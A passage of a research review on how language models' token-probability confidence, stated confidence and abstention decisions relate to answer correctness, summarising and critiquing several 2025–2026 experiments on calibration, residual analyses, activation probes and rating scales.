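| Post-decisional | Better | Yes | Further processing after the answer widens the gap, and a fresh answer follows the stated confidence |
| Positive-evidence bias | Usually worse | No clear prediction | Stated confidence rises when both options gain support equally, while token confidence stays put |
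| Variance neglect | The same | No | Both signals rise when signal and noise grow together, without a gain in accuracy |
| Second-order | Better or worse, depending on the noise in each sample | Yes | Committing to an answer changes the rating, and the two signals together rank answers better than either alone |

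## Controlled decision experiments on token and stated confidence

If token confidence is the evidence behind a language model's choice, it should behave like evidence when an experimenter varies the amount of evidence available. Psychologists run such tests with moving dots and patches of stripes. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, ran them on language models that accept images. Three related experiments examine what models do after answering, when they can keep, withhold or change the answer.

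### Token confidence when the strength of the evidence is known

In three simple visual tasks, the model said which of two patches of visual noise had the higher contrast, which of two circles was larger, and whether a rounded square was more angular or more round. The experimenters could vary the difference between the options from tiny to obvious.

They measured the gap between the logits of the two answers, $\text{LD} = z_A - z_B$. Its sign gives the model's choice. Its size is token confidence on another scale, so both measures rank the model's answers in the same order.

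A person who sees the same faint image twice may perceive it differently each time, but a language model computes the same logits whenever the input is the same. To get comparable variation, the team made many images at each level of difficulty and changed details that had no bearing on the answer, such as the exact noise pattern or a circle's position. If the logit gap behaves like the evidence $d$ in the first-order model, four things should follow:

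1. The model chooses an option more often as the image favours it more.
2. LD rises steadily as the image favours that option more.
3. Among images of equal difficulty, answers with a larger $|\text{LD}|$ are right more often.
4. As the task gets easier, $|\text{LD}|$ grows on right answers and shrinks on errors, which is the folded X.

The first two tests show only that the logits respond to the images, and a crude preference score could pass them. The third matters most to an overseer because it controls for question difficulty. Easy questions produce both large logit gaps and right answers, so without this control a signal could appear to track correctness when it only reflects difficulty.

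Qwen 2.5 7B passed all four tests in all three tasks. In the contrast task, the difference between the patches predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.86, and adding $|\text{LD}|$ raised the AUROC to 0.93. Two other models that answer without reasoning, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 12B, gave similar results with a few exceptions. Gemma 3's confidence on errors in the contrast task stayed flat instead of falling. Gemma 4 was right only 51% of the time in the size task, mostly because it favoured one answer, so the team left that task out.

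Gemini 3 Flash, a reasoning model, also passed in the contrast task. The team stopped its reasoning trace 90% of the way through and read the logits there, because the probabilities cluster near 1 once a model has settled on its answer. This measures a form of trace confidence, so the result provides little evidence about the probability of Gemini's final answer.

| Model | Folded X | No folded X |
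|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Contrast, size, shape, city populations | Blurred scenes (two tasks) |
| Gemma 3 12B | Size, shape, city populations | Contrast |
| Gemma 4 12B | Contrast, shape | None of the tasks analysed |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Contrast | Blurred scenes (two tasks) |

The city task tested memory instead of vision. Qwen chose the more populous city in each of 50,000 pairs and was right 62% of the time. The true population ratio only weakly predicted its individual choices. The third and fourth signatures still held, but $|\text{LD}|$ separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59 for both Qwen and Gemma 3. A signal can therefore pass all of these tests and still be of little use for deciding which answers to check.

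The results also don't determine which cognitive model is right, because several can produce a folded X. The four signatures don't show whether token confidence takes the quality of the evidence into account either, because stronger evidence in these tasks was also more reliable. A test for variance neglect would have to vary the noise independently of evidence strength and check whether a logit gap of a given size still corresponded to the same accuracy.

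### Blurred scenes

The full pattern did not appear in harder visual questions from CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes of simple objects with questions about them. The team blurred the pictures to different degrees and tested Qwen and Gemini on whether two groups contained equal numbers of objects, or whether an object of a certain kind was present.

$|\text{LD}|$ still improved predictions of correctness, raising the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07 over the amount of blur alone. In every comparison the team could estimate, it helped even after they accounted for features such as the number of objects and how crowded the scene was. On right answers, confidence rose as the picture got sharper. On errors, it was roughly flat in three of the four analyses and rose slightly in the fourth, Qwen's counting, although it should have fallen.

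Kumaran and colleagues regard this as unresolved rather than as a failure of the theory. In the contrast task, a change in the image favours one answer, whereas blur only removes information. Nobody knows how a model turns the remaining information into evidence for "equal" or "unequal", and until that is known, the theory makes no firm prediction about errors.

A more ordinary reason may also be that blur is plainly visible in a picture, so a model can judge how good its evidence is, like Rausch and Zehetleitner's driver in heavy rain. If the model partly allowed for the blur, its confidence on errors could stay flat, between the fall in the folded X and the rise in their double increase pattern.

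### Abstention in the contrast task

The team also tested whether token confidence predicts what a model does next. They showed Qwen the patches again with its own answer and let it either output the answer or abstain. The prompt told it to abstain if it did not think the answer had a 60% chance of being correct.

Qwen abstained on 87.7% of trials. The answers it kept were right 99.95% of the time, compared with 92.2% for all its answers. $|\text{LD}|$ predicted whether it abstained with an AUROC of 0.84, slightly better than the physical difference between the patches (0.80). A rule that withheld the answers with the smallest $|\text{LD}|$ would have matched Qwen's decisions on 91.6% of trials. Two unrelated rules with the same abstention rate would match on about 78%.

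The paper calls this near-optimal, which is a fair description of how Qwen ranked its answers, but Qwen withheld too many of them. The withheld answers were right 91.2% of the time, far above the 60% threshold in the instruction.

### Stated confidence and the decision to withhold an answer

That experiment did not involve stated confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared token and stated confidence on the same answers, using a design adapted from animal research. In the original design, a rat picks one of two sides and then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts again. How long it will wait indicates how sure it is.

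The language-model version has two phases. In the first, the model answers a question, then, in a separate call, receives the question and its answer and rates how likely the answer is to be correct. In the second, it receives the question and answer again and either passes the answer to an imaginary user or abstains, which replaces the answer with "I don't know". The model is not told about the second phase before it gives its rating, and the second-phase prompt does not include the rating.

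Kumaran tested four models without reasoning: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and from the science and engineering part of MMLU-Pro. The SimpleQA questions were given four answer options each for this test, while the MMLU-Pro questions have ten. Token confidence was the probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling. The models stated their confidence by picking one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

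Token confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in all eight combinations of model and question set. Its AUROC for correctness ranged from 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the labels. A second version of stated confidence, a number from 0 to 100, did about as badly as the labels, at 0.50 to 0.68.

Kumaran then calculated how well each signal predicted the later decision, and called the difference the decision-truth gap:

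$$\Delta_{DT} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

For Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, stated confidence predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.80 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.53, a gap of about 0.26. Across the eight combinations, this gap ranged from 0.05 to 0.26 for stated confidence, with a median of 0.13, and from −0.06 to 0.14 for token confidence, with a median of 0.02. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is best understood as a sign of "commit-readiness", the model's disposition to stand behind its answer.

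| Questions | Model | Correctness: token | Correctness: stated | Abstention: token | Abstention: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Gemma 3 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| SimpleQA | Gemma 4 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen 3 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 3 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
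| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

The paper's title seems to favor stated confidence slightly more than the table supports (the table gives AUROCs, with the labels as stated confidence). Averaged over the eight rows, the AUROC for predicting abstention was 0.74 for stated confidence and 0.73 for token confidence. For predicting correctness, the averages were 0.59 and 0.71. The gap between predicting abstention and predicting correctness is therefore larger for stated confidence almost entirely because stated confidence is worse at predicting correctness. Stated confidence was much better at predicting abstention only for Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, and for GPT-4o on the same questions token confidence was much better.

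The wording of the second prompt greatly affected how often models abstained but had little effect on the gaps. The standard version warned that some questions had no correct option and that it was better to be safe than sorry. Removing this warning lowered GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%. With either prompt, the gap for the labels exceeded 0.05 in seven of the eight combinations.

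### What the residual analyses can rule out

A gap does not show that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. If a model abstained whenever its confidence fell below 60%, confidence would predict abstention perfectly, however badly it predicted correctness. Kumaran recognises this and sets out two accounts. In the first, stated confidence $V$ is a noisy estimate of whether the answer is right:

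$$V = T + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{abstain if } V < \tau$$

Here $T$ is the model's evidence that the answer is correct, $\varepsilon$ is random error and $\tau$ is a threshold. The second account replaces $\varepsilon$ with $D$, a readiness to commit that is unrelated to correctness.

To choose between them, Kumaran used token confidence as a stand-in for $T$ and fitted a straight line to predict stated confidence from it. The residual is the stated confidence minus the line's prediction. If the line predicts 80% for an answer and the stated confidence is 95%, the residual is +15 points. The residual from the labels predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64. Its median AUROC for predicting correctness was 0.49, no better than chance.

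The reverse analysis removed stated confidence from token confidence. The remainder predicted both outcomes, with medians of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for abstention. The paper's most secure result is that token confidence contains information about correctness that stated confidence lacks, while stated confidence adds almost nothing to token confidence.

The case for a separate commitment signal is weaker. Kumaran argues that a leftover that predicts abstention favours the second account, because under the first the leftover is only noise and should predict neither outcome. But that noise is part of $V$, which determines whether the model abstains. Noise that lowers $V$ makes it more likely to fall below the threshold, so the leftover must predict abstention under the first account too.

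A worked case shows how strongly. Let $T$ and $\varepsilon$ be independent standard normal variables and let $\tau = 0$. For a given $\varepsilon$, the model commits if $T > -\varepsilon$, which has probability $\Phi(\varepsilon)$, the cumulative normal distribution. It commits half the time overall, so, with $\phi$ for the normal density, the noise has density

$$2\,\phi(\varepsilon)\,\Phi(\varepsilon)\ \text{ on committed answers}, \qquad 2\,\phi(\varepsilon)\,[1-\Phi(\varepsilon)]\ \text{ on withheld ones}.$$

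These are the densities of the larger and the smaller of two independent draws from a normal distribution. The AUROC is therefore the probability that the larger of one pair of draws exceeds the smaller of another pair. It does so unless the first pair are the two lowest of the four draws, which happens one time in six. The leftover noise predicts abstention with an AUROC of $5/6$, or 0.83, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.5, because correctness depends only on $T$.

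Noise alone produces the pattern that Kumaran takes as evidence of a commitment signal. Kumaran describes the selection effect for $D$ but does not apply it to $\varepsilon$. If both terms have the same distribution, the two accounts are mathematically identical, and no analysis of ratings, decisions and correctness could distinguish them.

The residual analysis does rule out one narrower explanation, that the leftover is only error that arose while the model was producing its rating. The model gave its rating in one call and made its decision in another, without seeing the rating, so such an error could not have affected the decision. The leftover would then have predicted abstention no better than chance, but it did better in every combination, though only slightly for GPT-4o on SimpleQA (0.54). The rating and the decision therefore share something that token confidence does not capture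 and that is not extra knowledge of the right answer.

It could still be an error in the model's estimate of correctness. Suppose a model overrates its answers to questions about famous people. If it assesses the same answer twice, it will probably overrate the answer both times, particularly since these models ran at temperature 0, which removes random variation from their choice of words. It would then state high confidence and commit to the answer because of the same poor estimate of correctness.

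Kumaran ran further checks that removed the effect of correctness from the ratings. For SimpleQA, the checks also removed the effect of question difficulty, measured by how often GPT-4o got each question right in 20 attempts. Stated confidence still predicted abstention in most cases. These checks have the same limitation, because controlling for whether an answer is right does not remove the model's mistakes in judging it.

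In several combinations, the leftover scored below 0.5 for correctness. Kumaran interprets this as an active reversal that counts against the first account, but some of it may come from tied ratings. When Gemma 4 rated its MMLU-Pro answers from 0 to 100, 98.6% of the ratings were exactly 100. Subtracting a line that rises with token confidence from nearly constant ratings gives a leftover that ranks answers in almost the reverse order of token confidence. Token confidence scored about 0.79 for correctness, so its reverse would score about 0.21, and the leftover scored 0.215. Kumaran sets this case aside as degenerate, but a ten-label scale also produces many ties, which push the score in the same direction. Ties should also lower the leftover's score for predicting abstention, so they cannot explain why it does predict abstention.

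The supplement also contains a comparison that the abstract leaves out. When the information shared by the two signals was removed from each, the labels did not predict abstention reliably better than token confidence did ($p = 0.23$).

Kumaran connects the findings to second-order models. The results fit such a model if its second evaluation is very noisy, but they do not show that evaluation catching mistakes the first one missed. When Kumaran used all three signals together to predict correctness, a median of about 2% of the explained variation was unique to either form of stated confidence.

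### The same test on reasoning models

Kumaran repeated the experiment with Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its reasoning mode. These models received their reasoning traces again when they rated their answers and when they decided whether to abstain. The repeat added two harder question sets to the first two: the hard part of SuperGPQA, which covers graduate-level subjects, and Humanity's Last Exam, whose expert-level questions had no answer options.

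The decision-truth gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of 0.16. The exception was Kimi K2 on Humanity's Last Exam, where nearly all ratings were at the top of the scale. The finding therefore extends to more models, but its meaning is still unsettled because the argument about thresholds applies here too.

Token confidence no longer clearly predicted correctness better than stated confidence. Stated confidence was the better predictor in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compute token confidence or a substitute for it.

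| Model | Questions | Token confidence or substitute | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | SimpleQA | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | MMLU-Pro | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | SuperGPQA, hard | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 235B | SimpleQA | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 235B | MMLU-Pro | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3 235B | SuperGPQA, hard | 0.56 | 0.64 |

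The AUROCs in the third column come from three different measurements. For SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, Kumaran measured trace confidence by cutting the trace at 95% of its length and reading the probabilities of the options there. For SuperGPQA the reading came after the whole trace, and for Humanity's Last Exam it came from the text of the answer. The timing affects the result, since Gemini's AUROC on SuperGPQA was 0.52 at the 95% point and 0.58 at the end.

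Stated confidence was therefore being compared with a weakened token-probability signal. Its AUROC in these seven cases was between 0.54 and 0.70, close to its AUROC in the models without reasoning. Its highest AUROC was 0.78, for GPT-oss-120B on MMLU-Pro, but the token probabilities needed for a comparison were not available for that model.

The residual analysis is also less informative for these models. After Kumaran removed correctness and the token reading, stated confidence kept a median of 87% of its power to predict abstention. But the token reading is such a poor proxy for the evidence here that removing it takes little away, and much of what remains could be ordinary evidence that the reading did not capture.

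### Reading the decision from the network's activations

Kumaran also examined the activations of two of the models to test whether, right after a model reads its own answer, they already indicate whether it will later abstain. For Gemma 4, Kumaran recorded activations at the token just after the answer, before the model had seen any mention of abstaining. Kumaran then trained two probes on them, one to predict whether the answer was correct and the other to predict whether the model would abstain.

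The probe for the decision reached an AUROC of 0.94, and the probe for correctness reached 0.66. A combination of the three confidence signals could match the correctness probe but fell about 0.12 short of the decision probe. In Gemma 3, the decision probe reached 0.95 and the correctness probe reached 0.64.

The first probe's large advantage would be expected whether Gemma's decisions reflected poor estimates of correctness or a separate readiness to commit. Gemma made its decision at temperature 0, from almost the same text plus a fixed instruction. The decision is therefore a fixed function of the input, and Gemma has already processed most of that input at the point where the probe is applied. Correctness also depends on the world, and a probe can't recover an answer that the network doesn't encode.

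As a control, Kumaran trained the same probes on the last token of the question. The decision probe fell to 0.68 and the correctness probe to 0.53. Kumaran takes this to mean that the decision signal emerges largely after the model has committed to an answer. But the options also come after that token, so processing them could explain part of the difference.

The two probes' directions were also almost unrelated, with a cosine of −0.01 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle). But the two labels were themselves almost unrelated in Gemma 4, which abstained on 14% of its right answers and 17% of its wrong ones. The result for Gemma 3 is more informative because its labels were more closely related. It abstained on 62% of its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones, and the cosine was still only −0.03.

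A further experiment changed the activations instead of reading them. Kumaran averaged Gemma 4's activations over the 100 answers with the highest stated confidence, subtracted the average for the 100 lowest, and called the difference $w_V$. A matching vector $w_T$ came from token confidence. To isolate what belonged to stated confidence alone, Kumaran removed the part of $w_V$ that lay along $w_T$:

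$$w_{V,\text{orth}} = w_V - (w_V\cdot\hat w_T)\,\hat w_T$$

Here $\hat w_T$ is $w_T$ scaled to length 1. Kumaran then added a multiple of the remaining vector to the activations just before the model chose whether to commit or abstain. The added vector was about 12% as long as the activation vector.

Pushing Gemma 4 towards low confidence made it abstain more often. Pushing it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it rarely abstained to begin with. The component specific to token confidence also changed the abstention rate. Gemma 4's decision to abstain therefore responds to both stated and token confidence, and the link between stated confidence and abstention is not just a coincidence in the ratings. However, either a commitment signal or a shared but faulty estimate of correctness could produce these effects. Kumaran did not run this test in Gemma 3 because the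 two vectors were so similar there (a cosine of about 0.80) that separating them would have meant little.

### The effect of seeing an earlier answer

In all of these experiments, the model rated an answer that the prompt presented as its own. An earlier study suggests that this presentation itself changes confidence. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let them change their answer. The second prompt either displayed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". It could also include advice from another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. This adviser was fictional, so the experimenters could choose its opinion.

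Gemma 3 12B changed its first answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the answer was visible and the adviser agreed or gave no answer, Gemma never changed it. The paper calls this tendency to keep a visible answer a choice-supportive bias, after a similar tendency in people, and also reports it in GPT-4o and o1-preview.

Gemma's extra tendency to keep its first answer looks like a bias rather than an inference. Fleming and Daw defend treating one's own choice as a clue because people forget their evidence, but a language model that reads the same question again still has all of it. Gemma's first answer was also sampled from its own probabilities at temperature 1, so it added no information about the city.

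Token confidence was the signal that changed. The experimenters measured the probability of the originally chosen option in both rounds, and it rose when the model could see its earlier answer. Token confidence is therefore not fixed for a given question and answer, and it can be higher after the model has seen its answer than while it was choosing.

Advice had a lopsided effect. Bayes' rule gives the right response to an adviser of known accuracy. If a model has 80% confidence in B and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says A, its confidence in B should fall to

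$$\frac{0.3\times0.8}{0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.2} = 0.63.$$

Kumaran and colleagues found that the models gave far more weight to opposing advice than to supporting advice, a difference that this calculation does not justify. A model that held too firmly to an unchallenged answer could still lose confidence in it too readily when advice contradicted it.

This may be another source of the component that stated confidence and abstention share. If seeing its own answers biases a model towards some of them more than others, it will rate those answers higher and be more willing to commit to them, whether or not they are right. The explanation requires the bias to vary between answers, because an equal boost to every answer would not change an AUROC. Nobody has yet tested it by hiding the answer's origin in the abstention experiment.

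### Whether models act on the confidence they state

If stated confidence guided a model's decisions, the model should abstain more often as the penalty for wrong answers rises. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost $\lambda$ points and abstaining scored 0. Answering is then worthwhile only if confidence is at least $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 50% with a penalty of 1, 91% with 10 and 99% with 100.

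In a single response, the models either answered and stated their confidence or abstained. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

The models almost never abstained, even under the highest penalties. Their average stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, which is appropriate because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 51% under penalties of 10 or more, where answering makes sense only above 91%. Its decisions matched the best policy for its own stated confidence on 19% of questions.

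Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, withholding any answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, this improved every model's score. Scores divided by $1+\lambda$ rose from −0.52 to −0.17 for Gemini 3 Flash and from −0.69 to just below zero for GPT-5-nano.

This improvement is only limited support for stated confidence, because all ten models still scored below zero, and withholding every answer would have scored zero. It shows that the models should have abstained more, but not that their stated confidence was a good guide to which questions to skip. The GPQA Diamond results are better evidence. Averaged over all penalties, nine of the ten models scored above zero there, and the threshold improved their scores by 0.02 to 0.11.

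Wang and colleagues thus disagree with the claim that stated confidence guides decisions, but their results and Kumaran's can both be correct because they measured different things. Kumaran's AUROCs describe which answers a model withholds first, while Wang and colleagues' experiment concerns how many it withholds when the penalties change. In the contrast task, for example, Qwen withheld its least certain answers first but withheld far too many. The way a prompt offers abstention may also matter. Kumaran's models faced a separate choice between committing and abstaining, usually with a warning attached, and some abstained on most questions. Wang and colleagues' models could abstain while answering, but rarely did.

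The penalty experiment also comes close to testing the commitment reading. A larger penalty for errors gives a model a reason not to commit to an answer, but doesn't make the answer any less likely to be right. If stated confidence reflected readiness to commit, it should fall along with willingness to answer. Stated confidence didn't change, but neither did willingness to answer, so the test is inconclusive. It would need models that become less willing to answer when the penalty rises.

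## Measurement audits that score the same answers in several ways

Kumaran found that token confidence was the better guide to correctness in all eight comparisons without reasoning, but read the token probabilities in only one way. A measurement audit keeps the answers fixed and varies how confidence in them is measured. If the better signal changes with the method, we can't tell which signal to trust from a comparison that used only one.

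### The text before the answer

Kim and Kang ran the most direct audit of this kind. They asked five open-weight chat models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, short factual questions from four question sets, for 20 combinations of model and question set. The prompt asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. They then kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade unchanged, and recomputed only the token confidence.

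Scoring an existing answer means giving the model some text, called the scoring context, then appending the answer and reading the probability of each answer token. Stated confidence did not change with the context, so its average AUROC stayed at 0.702, while token confidence depended heavily on the context.

| Text before the answer | Average token confidence | AUROC of token confidence |
|---|---|---|
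| Bare question | 0.15 | 0.568 |
| Bare question, with "Answer:" moved to the start of the model's reply | 0.19 | 0.549 |
| Request for a short guess only | 0.56 | 0.722 |
| The prompt that produced the answer (short guess and probability) | 0.73 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence therefore outperforms token confidence by 0.13 if the experimenter scores the answers after a bare question, but does worse by 0.06 under the prompt that produced them. Token confidence ranked the answers better under that prompt than after the bare question in all 20 combinations. This changed which signal was better in 13 of them, though the confidence intervals supported only eight of these reversals. Four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed the same shift.

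The ECE of token confidence averaged 0.31 in both contexts, but token confidence was too low in 18 of the 20 combinations after a bare question and too high in all 20 under the original prompt. The average ECE also doesn't reflect that token confidence ranked the answers fairly well in one context and barely ranked them in the other.

### Why the context changes the ranking

A token probability depends on the form of an answer as well as its content. Asked for the capital of Australia, a chat model might begin "The capital of Australia is". The bare word "Canberra" then gets a low probability as an opening, even if the model has no doubt about the city. For an answer of one token,

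$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{context}) = P(\text{short form}\mid\text{context})\times P(\text{answer}\mid\text{short form, context}).$$

Suppose a model answers one question correctly and another incorrectly. When the prompt contains only the question, the model has a 10% chance of giving a one-word reply to the first and a 40% chance for the second. If it does reply in one word, it gives its correct answer to the first with probability 0.9 and its wrong answer to the second with probability 0.5. Multiplying these probabilities gives token confidences of 0.09 for the correct answer and 0.20 for the wrong one, so the wrong answer ranks higher. If the prompt asks for one word and the model always complies, the confidences become 0.9 and 0.5, and the correct answer ranks higher.

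Kim and Kang do not split the probability this way, but their results fit the explanation. Asking for a short guess raised the AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. Adding the request for a probability lowered it by 0.002 or 0.033, depending on the order of the edits. On multiple-choice questions, even the simplest prompt asked for only a letter. There, the context changed the AUROC by just 0.043 on average and never changed which signal was better.

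The shift also arises partly because an answer tends to get a higher probability under the prompt that produced it. To measure this effect, Kim and Kang rescored a second set of answers, which the models had given when asked only for a short guess. The AUROC was 0.573 after a bare question, 0.775 under the short-guess prompt that produced these answers, and 0.730 under the confidence prompt, which had not produced them. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the instructions.

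For multiple-choice questions, experimenters can remove the effect of form by dividing the probability of the chosen letter by the total probability of the valid letters. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared results with and without this division on five small models. The ECE differed by 0.149 on average, and in the most extreme case it was 0.891 without the division and 0.066 with it. Papers commonly report both versions under the same name.

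An overseer who uses token confidence to judge a model's own answers should measure it under the prompt that produced those answers, and set any threshold under the same prompt. Kim and Kang fitted a calibration correction in one context and applied it in the other, which raised the Brier score, a measure of error, by 0.12 to 0.15. A correction fitted in the context where it was applied gave a score below 0.20. Published comparisons differ in which prompt they use. Twelve of them used fifteen methods in total, and the papers specified the context for eleven. Six of those eleven methods took the probability-based signal from a prompt that did not mention confidence, and five took it from one that did.

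### Stated confidence in a supplied answer

Kim and Kang also tested what affects stated confidence by inserting an answer of their choosing where the model's guess would go and letting the model write only the probability. Reinserting the model's own answer changed its average confidence by at most 0.022 in any combination, so the procedure itself had little effect on it.

On average, the models gave the reference answer only 0.056 more confidence than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. They rated the reference answer higher in 32% of pairs, the same in 46% and lower in 22%. With ties counted as half, this gives an AUROC of about 0.55, well below the 0.702 for the models' own answers across different questions.

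One explanation is that stated confidence follows the difficulty of the question more than the quality of the answer. A model that rates its answers higher on easy questions than on hard ones will rank them fairly well, even if it would have rated a rival answer just as highly. However, the supplied-answer test used mostly hard questions, because it required another model to have given a different wrong answer. The tested models answered only 24% of these questions correctly, so they may not have known which answer was right. They did take some account of the answer, since stated confidence fell to 0.18 when Kim and Kang inserted the answer to an unrelated question.

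The wording of a correct answer affected the models' confidence more than its correctness did. TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, lists several accepted forms of each answer, and the models gave the standard form 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative. When that alternative was used as the correct answer, they were slightly more confident in the wrong answer. They also gave their own wrong answers 0.044 more confidence than another model's, and about as much as the reference answer. They weren't told where each answer came from, so they may have favoured answers they were already likely to give rather than identified their own output.

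This limits how useful it is for an overseer to ask one model to rate another's answers, which is a common shortcut. A rating threshold chosen using a model's own answers may not suit answers from other sources.

### Three formats for the same rating

If stated confidence reflects a stable estimate, it should rank the answers in roughly the same order however it is requested. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested this on five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 questions from each of six sets, three on factual recall and three on mathematics. The researchers asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. In the last format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong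 one lost 2 and a pass scored 0.

The formats would count as consistent only if their rank correlation reached 0.60, a minimum set before the study was run. The correlation was 0.13 between the number and the labels, 0.25 between the labels and the choice to pass, and −0.07 between the number and the choice to pass.

The models' confidence scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, were nearly useless because 13,121 of the 15,000 were 90 or higher. Under the scoring rule, a model should answer when its confidence is above two-thirds, so it should never pass when it is 90% sure. But the models passed on 27% of the questions where they gave a score of 90 or higher.

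The correlations between formats could be low even if the models had a single rough estimate that none of the formats expressed well. When most ratings are tied near the top of a scale, this limits how strongly they can correlate with other measures, and a yes-or-no decision lowers the possible correlation further. Either way, an overseer has the same practical problem, because changing the format changes which answers look doubtful.

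### How a low calibration error misled

Ghosh and colleagues also compared stated confidence with sampling agreement and with a probe on the model's activations. All three had almost the same ECE (0.036 for stated confidence, 0.043 for agreement and 0.037 for the probe). They had predicted that agreement would be the best calibrated and stated confidence the worst.

The comparison had used different sets of questions for different signals. On the 842 questions that had all three signals, stated confidence ranked best on ECE and agreement ranked worst. The ranking was reversed on resolution and the overall Brier score.

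| Signal | ECE | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (five labels) | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement across ten samples | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence looked well calibrated because the team had recalibrated it for each combination of model and question set. The models were right on 28% of the matched questions, so unadjusted ratings around 90% would have overstated accuracy by about 60 percentage points. When ratings carry little information, recalibration replaces them with values near the average accuracy. This brings the ECE close to zero but gives the overseer nearly the same number for every answer. In nine of the ten combinations behind the table, recalibrated stated confidence never exceeded 50%.

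Agreement was 0.006 worse than stated confidence on reliability but 0.032 better on resolution, so its Brier score is better. Its true advantage may be larger than the twofold difference in resolution suggests, because some of both signals' resolution probably comes from differences in difficulty between the question sets, which recalibration builds into the scores. If the same amount were subtracted from each, agreement would have more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. Agreement also takes about ten times as much computation.

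These results come from small models of a single family, and the matched comparison covers only 10 of the 30 combinations. The study did not test token confidence. The data contradicted two of the study's five preregistered hypotheses (consistent formats and the calibration ranking), did not support a third, and partly supported a fourth. The team could not test the fifth, which compared a base model with its chat version, because the base model used essentially two of the five labels.

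### Round numbers, ceilings and missing ratings

Ratings also bunch at the top of the scale in much larger models. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The three numbers each model used most made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini gave a rating of exactly 100 to 68% of its answers, and 79% of those answers were correct. Despite the bunching, the ratings separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.88.

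Dai and Wang report that a confidence scale from 0 to 20 gave slightly better discrimination than one from 0 to 100 in all six models and in a seventh that they added as a check. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 made discrimination worse, because the models kept choosing numbers near 100 instead of spreading their ratings over the new range. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's ratings fell clearly outside the range.

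The advantage of the 0 to 20 scale is less certain than its consistency suggests. The main measure classed a rating as high if it exceeded a fixed share of the scale, such as 90%. Only the top rating passes that cut-off on the 0 to 10 scale, but the top two pass on the 0 to 20 scale. Some of the difference between scales could therefore come from where the cut-off falls among the ratings the models give most often.

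When a model's confidence ratings cluster on a few values, an overseer also has few thresholds to choose from. In Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Qwen3-32B used only eight values when it labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and more than half of its ratings were 95%. Withholding the least confident 24% of answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. Exceeding 98% required the next threshold, which withheld 40%. An overseer can get a finer scale from the probabilities of the digits in the rating, but only if the model's provider makes them available.

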